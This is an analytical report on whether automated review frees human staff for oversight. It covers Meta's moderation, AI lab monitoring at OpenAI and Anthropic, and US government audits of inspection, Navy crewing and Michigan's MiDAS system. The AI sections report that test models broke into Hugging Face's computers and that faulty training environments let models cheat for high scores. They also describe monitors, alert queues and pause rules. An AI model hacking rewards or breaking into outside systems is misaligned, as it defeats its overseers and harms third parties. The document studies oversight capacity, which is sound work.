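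Meta's evidence for quality comes from internal tests, in which the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. If these figures are right, replacing some human review was reasonable. But the models still make 87 errors for every 100 that people make, and somebody has to find and correct them. Under Lijo's model of checking, with the numbers used earlier, a 13% lower error rate justifies only about 40 seconds less checking per item. An average can also hide worse performance on satire or in languages with few speakers.

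Employees had more practical objections. One told the Financial Times that the models still removed harmless posts or made them less visible, and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Others said the performance measures were inadequate, a criticism Meta rejects. The company was also switching its moderation from Google's Gemini to its own new model, Muse Spark. Test results for one model don't necessarily apply to another, so the switch requires new checks while the contractors who might do them are leaving.

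The models learn from past decisions by human reviewers. As people decide fewer routine cases, Meta will have fewer recent examples of how to apply a changed rule or interpret a new slang word, unless it pays reviewers to produce them. A count of replaced requests also leaves out this loss of examples or the expense of preventing it.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to examine its moderation decisions, cautiously welcomed the March plan. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues wrote that the plan could benefit users as well as reviewers, who would see less harmful material. They also asked Meta to publish its test results, audit the models on their actual performance and accept independent oversight throughout the change.

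### Moderator counts under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish how many people moderate content in each official EU language and how much they use automation. These reports are the closest thing to a public record of content moderation staffing.

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2023) reports about 15,000 content reviewers worldwide, including employees, contractors and outsourced staff. Its table of reviewers for EU languages on Facebook and Instagram adds up to 1,238. Just under 2,000 more people around the world reviewed material such as nudity, for which language hardly matters. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) repeats that around 40,000 people work in safety and security but leaves out the sentence about 15,000 reviewers. The 40,000 includes many people who don't review content, so it could stay the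 same even if the number of reviewers fell by thousands.

The number of TikTok moderators for the EU barely changed between late 2023 and early 2024. Euronews (2024) reports 6,287 in the last quarter of 2023 and 6,354 in the first half of 2024, an increase of 1%. TikTok had reduced the number of moderators working in English, French and German and added people who didn't work in a specific language. These counts end before the changes at Meta began, so they can't serve as a comparison for 2025 or 2026.

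The record of automated decisions is more surprising. Facebook's reports show how many posts and other pieces of ordinary user content it removed and how many of those removals were automatic. I have converted the remainder, which presumably involved a human decision, into a daily average:

| Type of content | Automated share, Apr–Sep 2023 | Automated share, Jan–Jun 2025 | Other removals per day, 2023 | Other removals per day, 2025 |
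|---|---|---|---|---|
| All removals | 94% | 81% | 17,800 | 24,600 |
| Spam | 97% | 99% | 3,300 | 340 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 95% | 94% | 740 | 1,000 |
| Hate speech | 91% | 49% | 1,600 | 2,600 |
| Bullying and harassment | 73% | 15% | 1,500 | 6,400 |
| Violence and incitement | 73% | 11% | 1,700 | 3,400 |

The automated share fell, and people apparently removed almost 40% more content per day in 2025 than in 2023. A policy change probably explains part of this. Meta had narrowed its automatic searches to illegal content and the most severe violations, partly to reduce mistakes, and had loosened its rules on hate speech. Total removals per day fell by more than half. Some categories also changed between the reports, and the earlier report covers a few countries outside the EU.

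This pattern is compatible with reallocation, since bullying and threats often require more judgement than spam. But it would also appear if reviewers worked fewer hours. Suppose they used to find 20 violations by checking 100 posts, and software now screens out enough harmless posts that they find 24 by checking 60. Removals would rise by 20% while human reviews fell by 40%. The reports count removals but not the posts that reviewers checked and left up.

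Some work that people must do has clearly grown. Meta manually reviews all legal notices from users except duplicates. Excluding notices about intellectual property, users sent about 154,000 in the 2023 period and 525,000 in the first half of 2025. The true increase is smaller, because Meta was still introducing the forms in 2023. Complaints about removed content also rose, from 1.7 million to 2.3 million, but complaints about removed accounts fell by much more, from 13.2 million to 3.8 million.

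The 2025 report also gives a rough measure of automated errors, the share of automatic removals that Facebook later reversed. For ordinary user content, this share ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, and was 23.1% in Italian. Meta warns that Facebook reverses some removals that were correct and leaves some mistaken ones in place. Still, differences this large are a reason to keep competent reviewers for particular languages, even if the worldwide average is good.

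In 2023, Meta listed only three of those reviewers for Estonian, two for Latvian and one for Maltese. Saving a third of the Estonian reviewers' time wouldn't let Meta move one of the three elsewhere without leaving a gap. INACH, a network of organisations that work against online hate, compared several platforms' reports and found little capacity for smaller languages across them.

Even the headcounts are hard to compare. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains that moderators outside the EU also handle EU content in languages such as Spanish, while some inside it work in languages such as Turkish and Arabic. Meta corrected its counts for six of the 24 languages almost eight months after publication. More importantly, none of these numbers shows how many hours go into reviews or how thorough they are. If Meta moved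 200 people from spam to child safety, its table of reviewers by language wouldn't change.

Before Meta launches a new automated tool, it runs the tool without letting it act, logs what it would have done, and has people assess the results. This resembles a *shadow run*, a trial in which the software makes decisions that have no effect while people review everything as before. Meta uses the procedure to measure accuracy, but the same logs could provide better evidence about reviewers' workload by showing how many cases would still have needed a person, and for how long.

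### The reversal at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, software that talks to callers and answers simple questions. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, but its staffing forecast proved wrong within weeks.

The Finance Sector Union challenged the cuts at the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August, the bank reversed its decision and apologised. It said that its original assessment had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors and that the 45 roles were not redundant. The employees could keep their jobs, move to other roles in the bank or leave.

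The bank didn't say which considerations it had missed, but simple arithmetic would have raised doubts that 2,000 fewer calls a week could free 45 people. At 37.5 hours a week each, 45 people work almost 1,700 hours, so each call would have to take about 50 minutes. Allowing for leave, breaks and waiting between calls lowers that figure, but it is still long for the kind of question a bot can answer. The bank may have expected the number of calls to fall further.

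The bank and the union could also both have been right about the calls. If the bot handled 2,000 calls a week while the total grew by 3,000, it would save work compared with handling the same volume without it, but it would not free any of the existing staff. In its case for the job cuts, the bank gave only the 2,000 figure and not the change in total calls.

The mistake came to light quickly because customers were waiting on the phone and a union could challenge the bank's figures. A shortage of risk reviewers might go unnoticed for much longer, since a product that gets too little scrutiny still launches on time and any harm appears later. However, the bank's case concerns customer service, and it is evidence only about forecasting how many staff are needed. The bank had planned to cut the 45 jobs rather than move those people to harder reviews, so its reversal is not evidence about whether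 freed reviewers would have been moved to oversight work.

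## What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose about oversight staffing

Commonwealth Bank's forecasting mistake became public because a union could contest the figures. Outsiders have much less information about the companies that build the most capable AI models, which also depend on human reviewers. Staff at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, investigate alerts about their models' behaviour, check the tasks used to train the models, and decide whether risky research may go ahead. Both companies published a good deal about this work in 2026, mostly after models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. They described teams, rules and response times, but hardly ever reported how many hours staff spent on the work.

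### The engineers Anthropic moved to security

The largest reassignment either company has described began in early April 2026, when Anthropic's security team started directing a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. An unstated number of researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

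If the 150 engineers each spent 37.5 hours a week on this for ten weeks, they supplied about 56,000 hours. Those hours came from product work, since Anthropic's product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic doesn't credit automated review with freeing any of that time. AI coding tools may have made the engineers easier to spare, but if software had already freed their time, Anthropic would have had less reason to pause new features. Anthropic staffed the safety work by giving up product output for a few months, whereas Meta cut more than 100 risk jobs after it automated reviews.

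The results Anthropic lists are changes to its systems, such as giving fewer people and programs standing access to customer data or model files. These changes may well reduce how many problems reviewers have to catch, but they don't add hours of review. Anthropic also concedes in the post that the effort overlooked evaluations (tests of what a model can do), especially those run by outside organisations. The break-ins it disclosed in July happened in one of those outside test environments, so even a very large reassignment helps only with the risks that managers have thought of.

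### A queue that outgrew its reviewers

Anthropic is unusually frank about its shortage of capacity to review training environments. Its models learn partly by practising tasks in these simulated settings and receiving a score. If an environment is faulty, a model can get a high score by cheating and may learn to cheat elsewhere. Anthropic therefore built software that reviews every environment before and during training and flags suspicious ones for a person to judge.

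By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than this system could vet them, and faults were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them. This is an example of Naito's capacity condition. Automated review covered every environment, but each flag still needed human judgement, and the number of environments kept growing.

Anthropic responded in April by freezing all changes to the environments it was using in training for about a month. Staff rebuilt the review process, and the people who had made the environments tested and fixed them. More than 10% had problems, and each of those had to be repaired and recertified before it could return to training. The freeze gave reviewers time to catch up, but Anthropic went without new or improved environments during that time.

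Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training too long. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, so each escalation will probably take longer. At the end of August, some high-risk environments were still on hold awaiting manual review. More staff could prevent wrong dismissals if reviewers were rushed, but not if the criteria were unclear, and we can't tell which was the case without knowing the number of reviewers or the length of the queue.

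### What OpenAI's alert figures count

OpenAI uses software to monitor the AI agents that write code inside the company. In March 2026, it released figures covering five months and tens of millions of agent sessions, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts, and none triggered alerts at the highest level. Members of a safety oversight team and a security incident team reviewed the moderate alerts, many of which came from staff deliberately testing the system.

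If "tens of millions" means 20 million, one session in 20,000 led to a moderate alert. Reading all 20 million at three minutes each would take a million hours, or five months' work for about 1,200 full-time people. OpenAI never had that many people reading these sessions, so it had no such staff to release, although on the same-volume baseline the monitor could look like an enormous reduction in work. The monitor covered sessions that would otherwise have gone mostly unread. The software company that He and colleagues studied, by contrast, could let AI reviews replace some human ones because people had been reviewing most of its code.

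If the baseline is staffing before the monitor, the monitor created work. A thousand alerts in five months is about nine per working day. Reviewing them would occupy slightly more than one person if each alert took an hour, and about nine people if each took a full day. A serious alert could take much longer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, describes response teams that establish an incident's cause, scope and impact. The company must then fix the underlying problem and work out whether it has to notify the authorities.

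A low number of alerts doesn't prove that reviewers have a light workload. A company decides how serious something must be before a person sees it, and may set that threshold partly by how many cases its staff can handle.

The extra coverage can still be well worth the hours it takes. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had reported through other channels, and some they hadn't. By October 2026, according to The Tribune, OpenAI had extended monitoring to all trial-and-error training and all evaluations that involve models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship. It also monitored all internal use of its coding agent, Codex.

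OpenAI tested the wider system on a simulation of its worst known incident, in which its agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system could have alerted the security team more than 30 hours before the actual break-in. This is a good argument for the monitoring, although OpenAI already understood the incident, but it doesn't show that the monitoring saves anyone time. Wider coverage probably produces more alerts for people to judge, and the March figures come from a much narrower system.

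#### People on call

Responding quickly to alerts also takes staff time, even when nothing happens. The Tribune reports that during an incident in September 2026, a person began reviewing an alert three minutes after the software raised it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the safety, security and research teams are all paged for the most urgent alerts and are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

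Keeping one person from each of the three teams on duty at all times would take more than thirteen full-time posts. The staff time actually used may be much lower, because people on call can usually do other work or sleep until they are paged.

Pausing by default is a sensible rule for a team that might be understaffed. If nobody can settle the question in half an hour, research stops, and managers will notice the delay. But the rule also gives people a reason to call an alert false when they aren't sure, because a pause holds up their colleagues' work. The wrongly dismissed flags at Anthropic suggest this risk deserves attention.

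### Who reviews the safety cases?

Other new procedures add human work from the start. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of an activity. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any trial-and-error training of the most advanced models. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still writing the framework.

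*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI had a firmer rule for its own research, requiring every job that uses AI agents to be linked to an approved safety case. It also describes a new central system that can cut a job off from the company's models, but it doesn't name the people who approve the cases or give the time they spend on each.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of safety leaders from across the company. According to OpenAI's announcement of an update to its policy on severe risks, the group reviews whether safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. A few senior people could hardly examine every research job in depth. Their review adds to oversight capacity only if leaders act on what they find, since the group can't approve or stop a deployment itself. The on-call teams have more direct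 authority over a narrower question, because they are expected to pause suspicious jobs themselves.

The workload depends heavily on how many jobs can share one safety case. Suppose researchers submit 50 cases a week and each takes a reviewer four hours. Reviewing them would take 200 hours a week, or more than five full-time posts, not counting the time researchers spend writing the cases. If one case could cover a group of similar experiments, the company might need only five cases a week, which would take 20 hours to review. Like Meta's instant decisions, this arrangement relies on a judgement made in advance, so it works only if the experiments really are alike.

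OpenAI's guidelines also call for manual review of training data and an on-call person whom the system can alert, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed its paused research jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume, and in August a significant number were still waiting for stronger security. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for staff time.

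In that account, OpenAI comes closest to describing a staffing offset when it says it expects models to "soon drive most security work", which would let its safeguards grow along with the models' abilities. This might free security engineers, or at least let the company avoid hiring more of them. But OpenAI gives no date or number of hours, and a security engineer whose routine testing has been taken over by a model isn't necessarily qualified to judge a safety case.

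#### Outside assessors

In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Capacity figures are rarely given, but the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months, which is about 3,900 hours if all of them work full time.

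Apollo will use those hours to test whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether the company would notice. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from them. This is serious scrutiny by competent people, but it falls short of oversight capacity as defined here because thezvi describes a right to investigate and publish, with no power to stop a training run. The work also takes up the time of OpenAI's researchers, who will discuss their own work with the assessors. Apollo can publish what it learns from those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

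### Counting safety staff from outside

In a March 2026 column that appeared in Mint, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist estimated that 373 people worked full time on AI safety at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, or about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. The companies had declined to provide their own numbers, so the columnist turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources.

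The count could be too low because it misses people whose online profiles don't mention safety work. It could also be too high, because Glass.ai included fellows on temporary contracts and people who take part in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting faults. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind objected that the estimates were too low, but again declined to provide better ones. xAI didn't respond.

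Anthropic's objection was the most specific. The company said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that the estimate of 119 safety staff "materially understates the number of people whose day job is reducing risks". This is plausible. Anthropic says that many of its safety goals for the coming years will need large efforts by people in many departments. A few weeks after the column appeared, it moved more engineers to security, reliability and privacy than Glass.ai had counted as safety staff in the whole company.

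However, when safety is part of everybody's job, it is harder to know how many hours anyone spends on it. An engineer who builds products and also reviews safety questions might spend twenty hours a week on the reviews, or only two, or none during a busy launch. Even an exact headcount wouldn't measure oversight capacity, because many of the 373 are probably researchers who study how to make future models safer, and that work doesn't involve reviewing alerts.

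#### The 20% computing pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Within a year, according to Mint, OpenAI had dissolved the team and both leaders had left.

In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share. When Leike resigned, he wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Although the pledge included a number, it was hard to check because it didn't specify how much the team should receive in any particular year.

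In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to produce their output. This is different from the research team's 20%, which was supposed to be a share of the company's whole supply. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month in an interview quoted by thezvi that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, but he gave no amount.

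Computing power can reduce the need for reviewers if it helps software settle more cases correctly, or increase the need if the software finds more problems. Neither 20% figure therefore shows how many people were available to make decisions.

### The figures that would settle the question

To show whether automation has freed people for oversight, a laboratory would have to publish these figures for comparable periods before and after a change:

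- The hours people spent reviewing alerts, training environments and safety cases, with a separate total for each task.
- The number of cases that arrived, the number people decided and the number still waiting.
- The number of reviewers on each task, the share of their week they gave to it, and whether they could stop the work themselves.
- The hours people spent on new duties, including maintaining the monitors, writing safety cases and being on call.
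- The share of dismissed alerts that a second reviewer later judged to be real, and the number of alerts in that check.
- The source of any added staff, the work they gave up, and the date they went back to it.

Publishing some of these figures could create a security risk, for example by revealing how many people are on call on a Sunday night or which kinds of alert wait longest. But quarterly totals would help an attacker very little, and outside assessors could check the detailed records in confidence. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably have some of the figures already, since a company that pages its staff and certifies training environments needs a record of who responded and what they decided. Hours spent on safety would be harder to report, because people who split their week between product work and safety may never have recorded how much time they spent on each.

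## Government audits of earlier promises to free staff

Government auditors can demand the kind of staffing records that AI laboratories keep private. Public agencies promised to free their staff for more important work long before they could use AI to do it. Auditors in the United States have examined programmes that moved food inspectors away from the slaughter line, cut the crews of Navy ships, and automated decisions about who had committed benefit fraud in Michigan.

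### Inspectors who left the slaughter line

The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), has inspectors look at every carcass in plants that sell meat or poultry across state lines. In a traditional chicken plant, up to four inspectors stand at each line, and each checks up to 35 birds a minute for disease and faecal contamination, but also for bruises and feathers. Their colleagues off the line check sanitation, test for bacteria and examine small batches of birds more closely.

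In 1998, FSIS began pilot projects in which plant employees sorted the carcasses and discarded the bad ones before an inspector saw them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined these pilots in *Food Safety* (2013). GAO reported that FSIS wanted to free inspectors from the line to do additional checks in the areas of greatest risk. Companies now make almost the same promise about AI, with software in place of the plant workers.

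GAO found that FSIS hadn't evaluated the pilots thoroughly, although FSIS had said it would. FSIS's report on chicken plants used only short periods from more than a decade of data, because most records were on paper forms at individual plants. It wrote no report on the turkey plants. For the pork plants, it hadn't collected information on changes in the number of inspectors or on the pilot's cost to the agency, so it would have struggled to show that it was using inspectors more effectively.

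FSIS defended the reform by claiming that inspectors in pilot plants checked for faecal contamination four times as often as those elsewhere (Government Executive, *USDA*, 2013). The department also accepted GAO's two recommendations, and GAO has since closed both. It closed the pork recommendation after FSIS added more years of data and compared inspection activities in pilot plants with those in other plants.

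A permanent rule in 2014 let chicken and turkey plants choose the new system. FSIS (2014) described the change as "shifting Agency resources" towards checks off the line. *Food Safety and Inspection Service's Oversight of the New Poultry Inspection System* (2018), an audit by the USDA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, includes the staffing assumption. Under the old systems, each line had up to four inspectors, and a single off-line inspector covered all the lines in a plant. Under the new system, each line has one on-line and one off-line inspector.

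A plant with two lines could therefore go from nine inspectors per shift to four. Six inspectors would leave the lines, one would move to off-line checks, and the other five positions would be cut. A plant with one line would get no extra off-line inspector. FSIS expected to need up to 630 fewer positions across the country, so the plan included a good deal of diversion from the start.

The inspector who remains on the line also has much less time for each bird. At 140 birds a minute, four inspectors sharing the work have 1.7 seconds per bird, while one working alone has less than half a second. FSIS answers that plant workers have already removed most of the bad birds. But all 11 interest groups that GAO consulted pointed out that FSIS neither required nor standardised training for these workers, and four saw a conflict of interest in letting a company that profits from a fast line do its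 own sorting. Meta's risk review raises a similar problem, since product teams that want to launch confirm their own compliance with the requirements.

### More checks, as promised

Inspectors did carry out the extra checks. Alvares (2017), in *Update on Preliminary Analysis of Modernization of Poultry Slaughter*, found the promised fourfold increase in contamination checks at 18 plants. A fuller count followed in FSIS's *Modernization of Poultry Slaughter Inspection* (2019), which covers 72 plants that had not been in the pilot. It compares three months before each plant's switch with three months after, leaving out the 30 days on either side of the switch. I have combined some of its categories:

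| Off-line task | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination checks | 36,948 | 141,676 | +283% |
| Quality checks, for defects such as feathers | 44,030 | 562 | −99% |
| Checks of sanitation procedures | 13,557 | 15,922 | +17% |
| Checks of the plant's hazard controls | 3,844 | 5,368 | +40% |
| Checks of good commercial practices | 9,368 | 9,703 | +4% |
| Other | 2,006 | 2,200 | +10% |
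| All of these | 109,753 | 175,431 | +60% |

This is the clearest case in the public record of an organisation promising more of a particular check and then delivering it. Inspectors also seem to have done the extra checks properly. They wrote 1,238 reports of contamination after the switch, up from 381 before, and the share of checks that found a problem fell only slightly, from 1.02% to 0.87%. We might expect a much larger fall if they had rushed the extra checks.

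However, off-line work increased less than the first row suggests, because inspectors almost stopped doing quality checks, which also involved examining ten birds at a time. If a quality check takes as long as a contamination check, the time saved on quality checks would cover about two fifths of the extra contamination checks. The rest probably required more off-line hours, but FSIS counted tasks rather than hours.

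Task counts can also be inflated by accident. Inspectors at two plants recorded each part they examined as a separate task, which raised the apparent national increase in hazard-control checks from 40% to 83%, so the table leaves those plants out of that row. Inspectors may also complete a task without doing it thoroughly. Quality Assurance Magazine's *Food safety, humane slaughter laws ignored* describes an Inspector General's report on pork plants, which found that inspectors at 8 of the 30 plants visited didn't always examine the internal organs as the rules required. In another audit, on humane treatment of animals, the USDA Office of Inspector General recommended that FSIS be able to support the time its inspectors spend on the required checks.

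#### Did the food become safer?

FSIS wanted the extra checks because it expected them to reduce harmful bacteria. Alvares found no significant change in bacteria levels at 55 plants that switched. Salmonella fell across the industry, from 2.8% of samples to 1.5%, after the rule required every poultry plant to test for bacteria and prevent contamination. That drop can't be credited to the new use of inspectors because it includes plants that kept the old system.

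"No significant change" can still be a reasonable result for a programme that was expected to cut up to 630 posts, since FSIS may have achieved the same safety with fewer people. But FSIS had justified the reform by saying it would improve safety, and this result doesn't show an improvement.

The full evaluation was slow to start. FSIS had promised to do it after plants had "fully implemented" the system "on a wide scale", but it didn't define the phrase. When the USDA Office of Inspector General asked for a definition in 2018, FSIS set the threshold at half of national slaughter volume, which the system had just passed. FSIS then planned to report on inspection tasks in 2019, bacteria in 2021 and human illness in 2022.

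In *Final Action Verification* (2024), auditors at the USDA Office of Inspector General confirmed that the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) had supplied enough documents to close both of the office's recommendations. They made no site visits and gave no opinion on whether the measures had worked. Auditors can therefore close a recommendation when an agency has written a plan to evaluate a promise, even if no one has shown that the promise was kept.

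### Pork, and the speed of the line

A similar rule for pork followed in October 2019. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Report flags update of hog inspections* cites a Washington Post report that the rule cut the number of federal inspectors in some plants by 40%. An Inspector General's audit of the rule in 2020 dealt with how FSIS had analysed the safety of plant workers, according to Food Safety News' *FSIS gains some in push back with OIG over process audit* (2020). The auditors criticised the data behind that analysis. Rural Radio Network's *USDA report flags concern with worker safety data* reports that FSIS replied that the analysis wasn't a basis for the rule and that the auditors had exaggerated minor omissions. These sources don't establish what the freed inspectors went on to do.

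The rule also removed the limit of 1,106 pigs an hour. A federal court restored the limit in 2021 because FSIS had ignored public comments on worker safety, but left the rest of the rule in force. FSIS then let six plants run at up to 1,450 pigs an hour as a trial. In *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System (NSIS)* (February 2026), FSIS proposed removing the limit again for plants under the new system. FSIS has separately proposed raising the limit for turkeys from 55 to 60 a minute.

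Line speed sets the volume in the workload formula. At 1,106 pigs an hour, an inspector at a fixed position has 3.3 seconds for each carcass, and at 1,450 the inspector has 2.5. At the higher speed, the plant handles 31% more carcasses with the same inspectors on the line. This is a saving against the same-volume baseline, but it frees no inspectors for off-line checks. FSIS's middle estimate is that the change would be worth $262 million a year to the industry and $1.6 million to the agency.

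FSIS argues that the faster plants stay clean. From 2022 to 2025, inspectors recorded a breach of the general sanitation rule in 0.73% of checks at the six trial plants and 5.86% at comparable traditional ones. The six plants had applied to join the trial, so they may already have been better run. Inspectors short of time could also find fewer breaches, although the plants' own samples had a low rate of Salmonella (1.63%), which is some evidence against that. The Safe Food Coalition (2026), which represents consumer groups, objected that FSIS already does too little to protect people from foodborne illness in pork.

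Under the proposal, the inspector in charge can still slow the line when there isn't enough time to examine each carcass properly, a protection that most AI review lacks. If a software reviewer had the same power, a backlog of code changes too large for the team would delay new submissions instead of leading to more silent approvals.

### The Navy's savings and the repair bill

In 2001, the US Navy began to reduce the crews of its surface ships under a policy it called "optimal manning". WTKR's *Government watchdog says Navy needs to address ship manning* (2017) reports that the Navy wanted to make the workload more efficient, but concluded in 2010 that the policy had harmed readiness. It then restored some of the crew it had cut. The Navy had assumed that fewer people could do the work a ship needs, or that some of this work was unnecessary.

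GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) reports that smaller crews reduced personnel costs for most types of ship, even after the Navy partly restored crew sizes. But maintenance costs rose enough to offset the saving, and the maintenance backlog grew. Total costs and backlogs kept rising for most types of ship after the policy of smaller crews ended.

Sailors do much of a ship's routine upkeep, such as cleaning, painting and small repairs. Suppose the Navy removes 20 sailors from a ship, each of whom costs $100,000 a year and spends ten hours a week on upkeep. The personnel budget falls by $2 million. But about 10,000 hours of upkeep go undone each year unless the remaining crew can take them on, and some of the rust and worn parts get worse. If a shipyard later needs 15,000 hours to repair the damage, at $140 an hour, the repairs cost $2.1 million. The Navy has then lost money, even though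 the manager responsible for the crew budget can still report a saving of $2 million.

These dollar figures are invented, and smaller crews may not explain the whole increase in maintenance costs, since ships also age and longer deployments wear them out faster. Navy Times' *Navy masking extent of manning shortfalls in the surface fleet* (2021) quotes GAO's more careful wording, that the crew reductions "corresponded with" maintenance increases larger than the personnel savings. Still, in GAO's *The Size and Composition of Navy Ship Crews* (2017), John Pendleton, the GAO director responsible for the work, called the outcome an illustration of the "no-such-thing-as-a-free-lunch adage."

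The same thing can easily happen with AI review. As in Lijo's model of over-trust, a review team can report a saving while the errors it misses cost other managers more than it saved, perhaps in customer support, legal claims or emergency repairs. An auditor who looked only at the review team's records would see the saving but not those costs. GAO found the problem because it examined the whole cost of running a ship.

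Work can also move to another budget by design. Poultry companies had to hire people to take over carcass sorting from federal inspectors, so part of the government's saving became an expense for industry. This isn't necessarily wasteful, since the companies could run their plants more flexibly in return, but counting the inspectors removed overstates how much work disappeared.

#### Crews after 2017

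The Navy's staffing problems continued after the policy ended. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2024) reports that crewing shortfalls contributed to two Navy ships' fatal collisions in the summer of 2017. In 2021, GAO reported that the Navy routinely gave ships fewer people than its own workload studies found they needed to operate safely. In a survey of officers, an estimated 67% had slept five hours or less a day on their latest deployment. In December 2020, the Navy had ordered ships to follow its fatigue guidelines, but it lacked good information on how tired sailors were.

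By 2024, GAO was criticizing the staffing data themselves. The Navy measures how many of a ship's positions are filled and whether the people in them have the right skills, and GAO found neither measure reliable enough. More than twenty years after the first cuts, the Navy still couldn't accurately measure its crew shortfalls. It also didn't consistently use its approved staffing requirements when making decisions, according to Marine Log's *GAO to Navy*.

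### Fraud decisions without people in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to make findings of benefit fraud, often without any human review. The auditors' published findings concern errors, notices and appeals more than staff hours. The case is therefore better evidence about the harm from removing reviewers than about how those reviewers then spent their time.

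In 2016, staff at the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed more than 20,000 fully automated fraud decisions, and the Associated Press (2017) reports an error rate of 93%. The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had had some involvement. By May 2017 it had re-examined 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

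The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap between 93% and 47.5% doesn't measure how much the staff helped. The 47.5% figure is still alarming, because a person took part in every one of those decisions. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged the quarterly wages that employers reported. This can make somebody who worked in January and claimed benefits in March look as if they earned wages in both months. A reviewer who accepts the averaged figure will confirm the accusation even if they read the rest of the file carefully.

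Some of the work moved to the courts and to the people accused. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) describes a state audit that found the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. If each case took a judge one hour, clearing the backlog would take 14 judges about a year. Not all of these appeals concerned fraud, and some backlog would have existed anyway. But claimants and their lawyers also took time off and travelled to hearings, and none of that time appears in the agency's budget.

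The agency said it generally agreed with the audit and had already begun to make changes. It had stopped the fully automatic decisions in August 2015, and from then on only trained staff could decide that somebody had committed fraud. It also had to re-examine about 48,000 old cases. At half an hour each, this would take 24,000 hours, or the work of more than twelve people for a year. The agency therefore had to spend later some of any time it had saved by not reviewing these cases in 2014. Compensation for the people it had wrongly accused still had to be settled separately.

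MiDAS remained in use. A 2023 audit found that the agency had programmed its fraud software incorrectly and had set penalties too low in about half of the cases, Michigan Capitol Confidential reports. In its reply, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) blamed an ageing computer system for many of its difficulties and planned to replace MiDAS. Bringing people back to decide fraud cases had not been enough to make the software reliable, though the later errors mostly favoured claimants.

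### How far the lessons apply to AI review

FSIS promised that one off-line inspector per line would examine ten birds for contamination once an hour instead of twice a shift. Auditors could check this promise because it specified the task, how often it would be done and who would do it. Meta promised to rely on people for "novel or complex issues" without specifying any of these, so even an auditor with full access to Meta's records would first have to decide what to count.

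The order of events also mattered. FSIS switched plants in groups, and its officials reviewed staffing needs and arranged training before inspectors changed jobs. The Navy reduced its crews and concluded only in 2010 that this had harmed readiness. A company that dismisses its reviewers when the software starts takes the same risk, because experienced people may have found other jobs by the time the extra work appears. Commonwealth Bank could reverse its decision within weeks partly because the 45 employees were still there.

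Baselines should be easier to establish for AI review than they were for slaughterhouses with paper records. A company can often reconstruct its earlier workload from its review software, even if nobody planned to measure it. Like FSIS, though, it would have counts of tasks but not the hours spent on them.

These error rates don't carry over to modern language models. MiDAS applied fixed rules, while a language model might well notice that a claimant stopped working in February. Its errors will be different and perhaps much rarer. But as with MiDAS, one fault can affect thousands of decisions before anybody looks at them, whereas twenty human reviewers are less likely to all make the same mistake. Poultry sorting differs from both because the work passed from one group of people to another, and the inspectors could watch their replacements.

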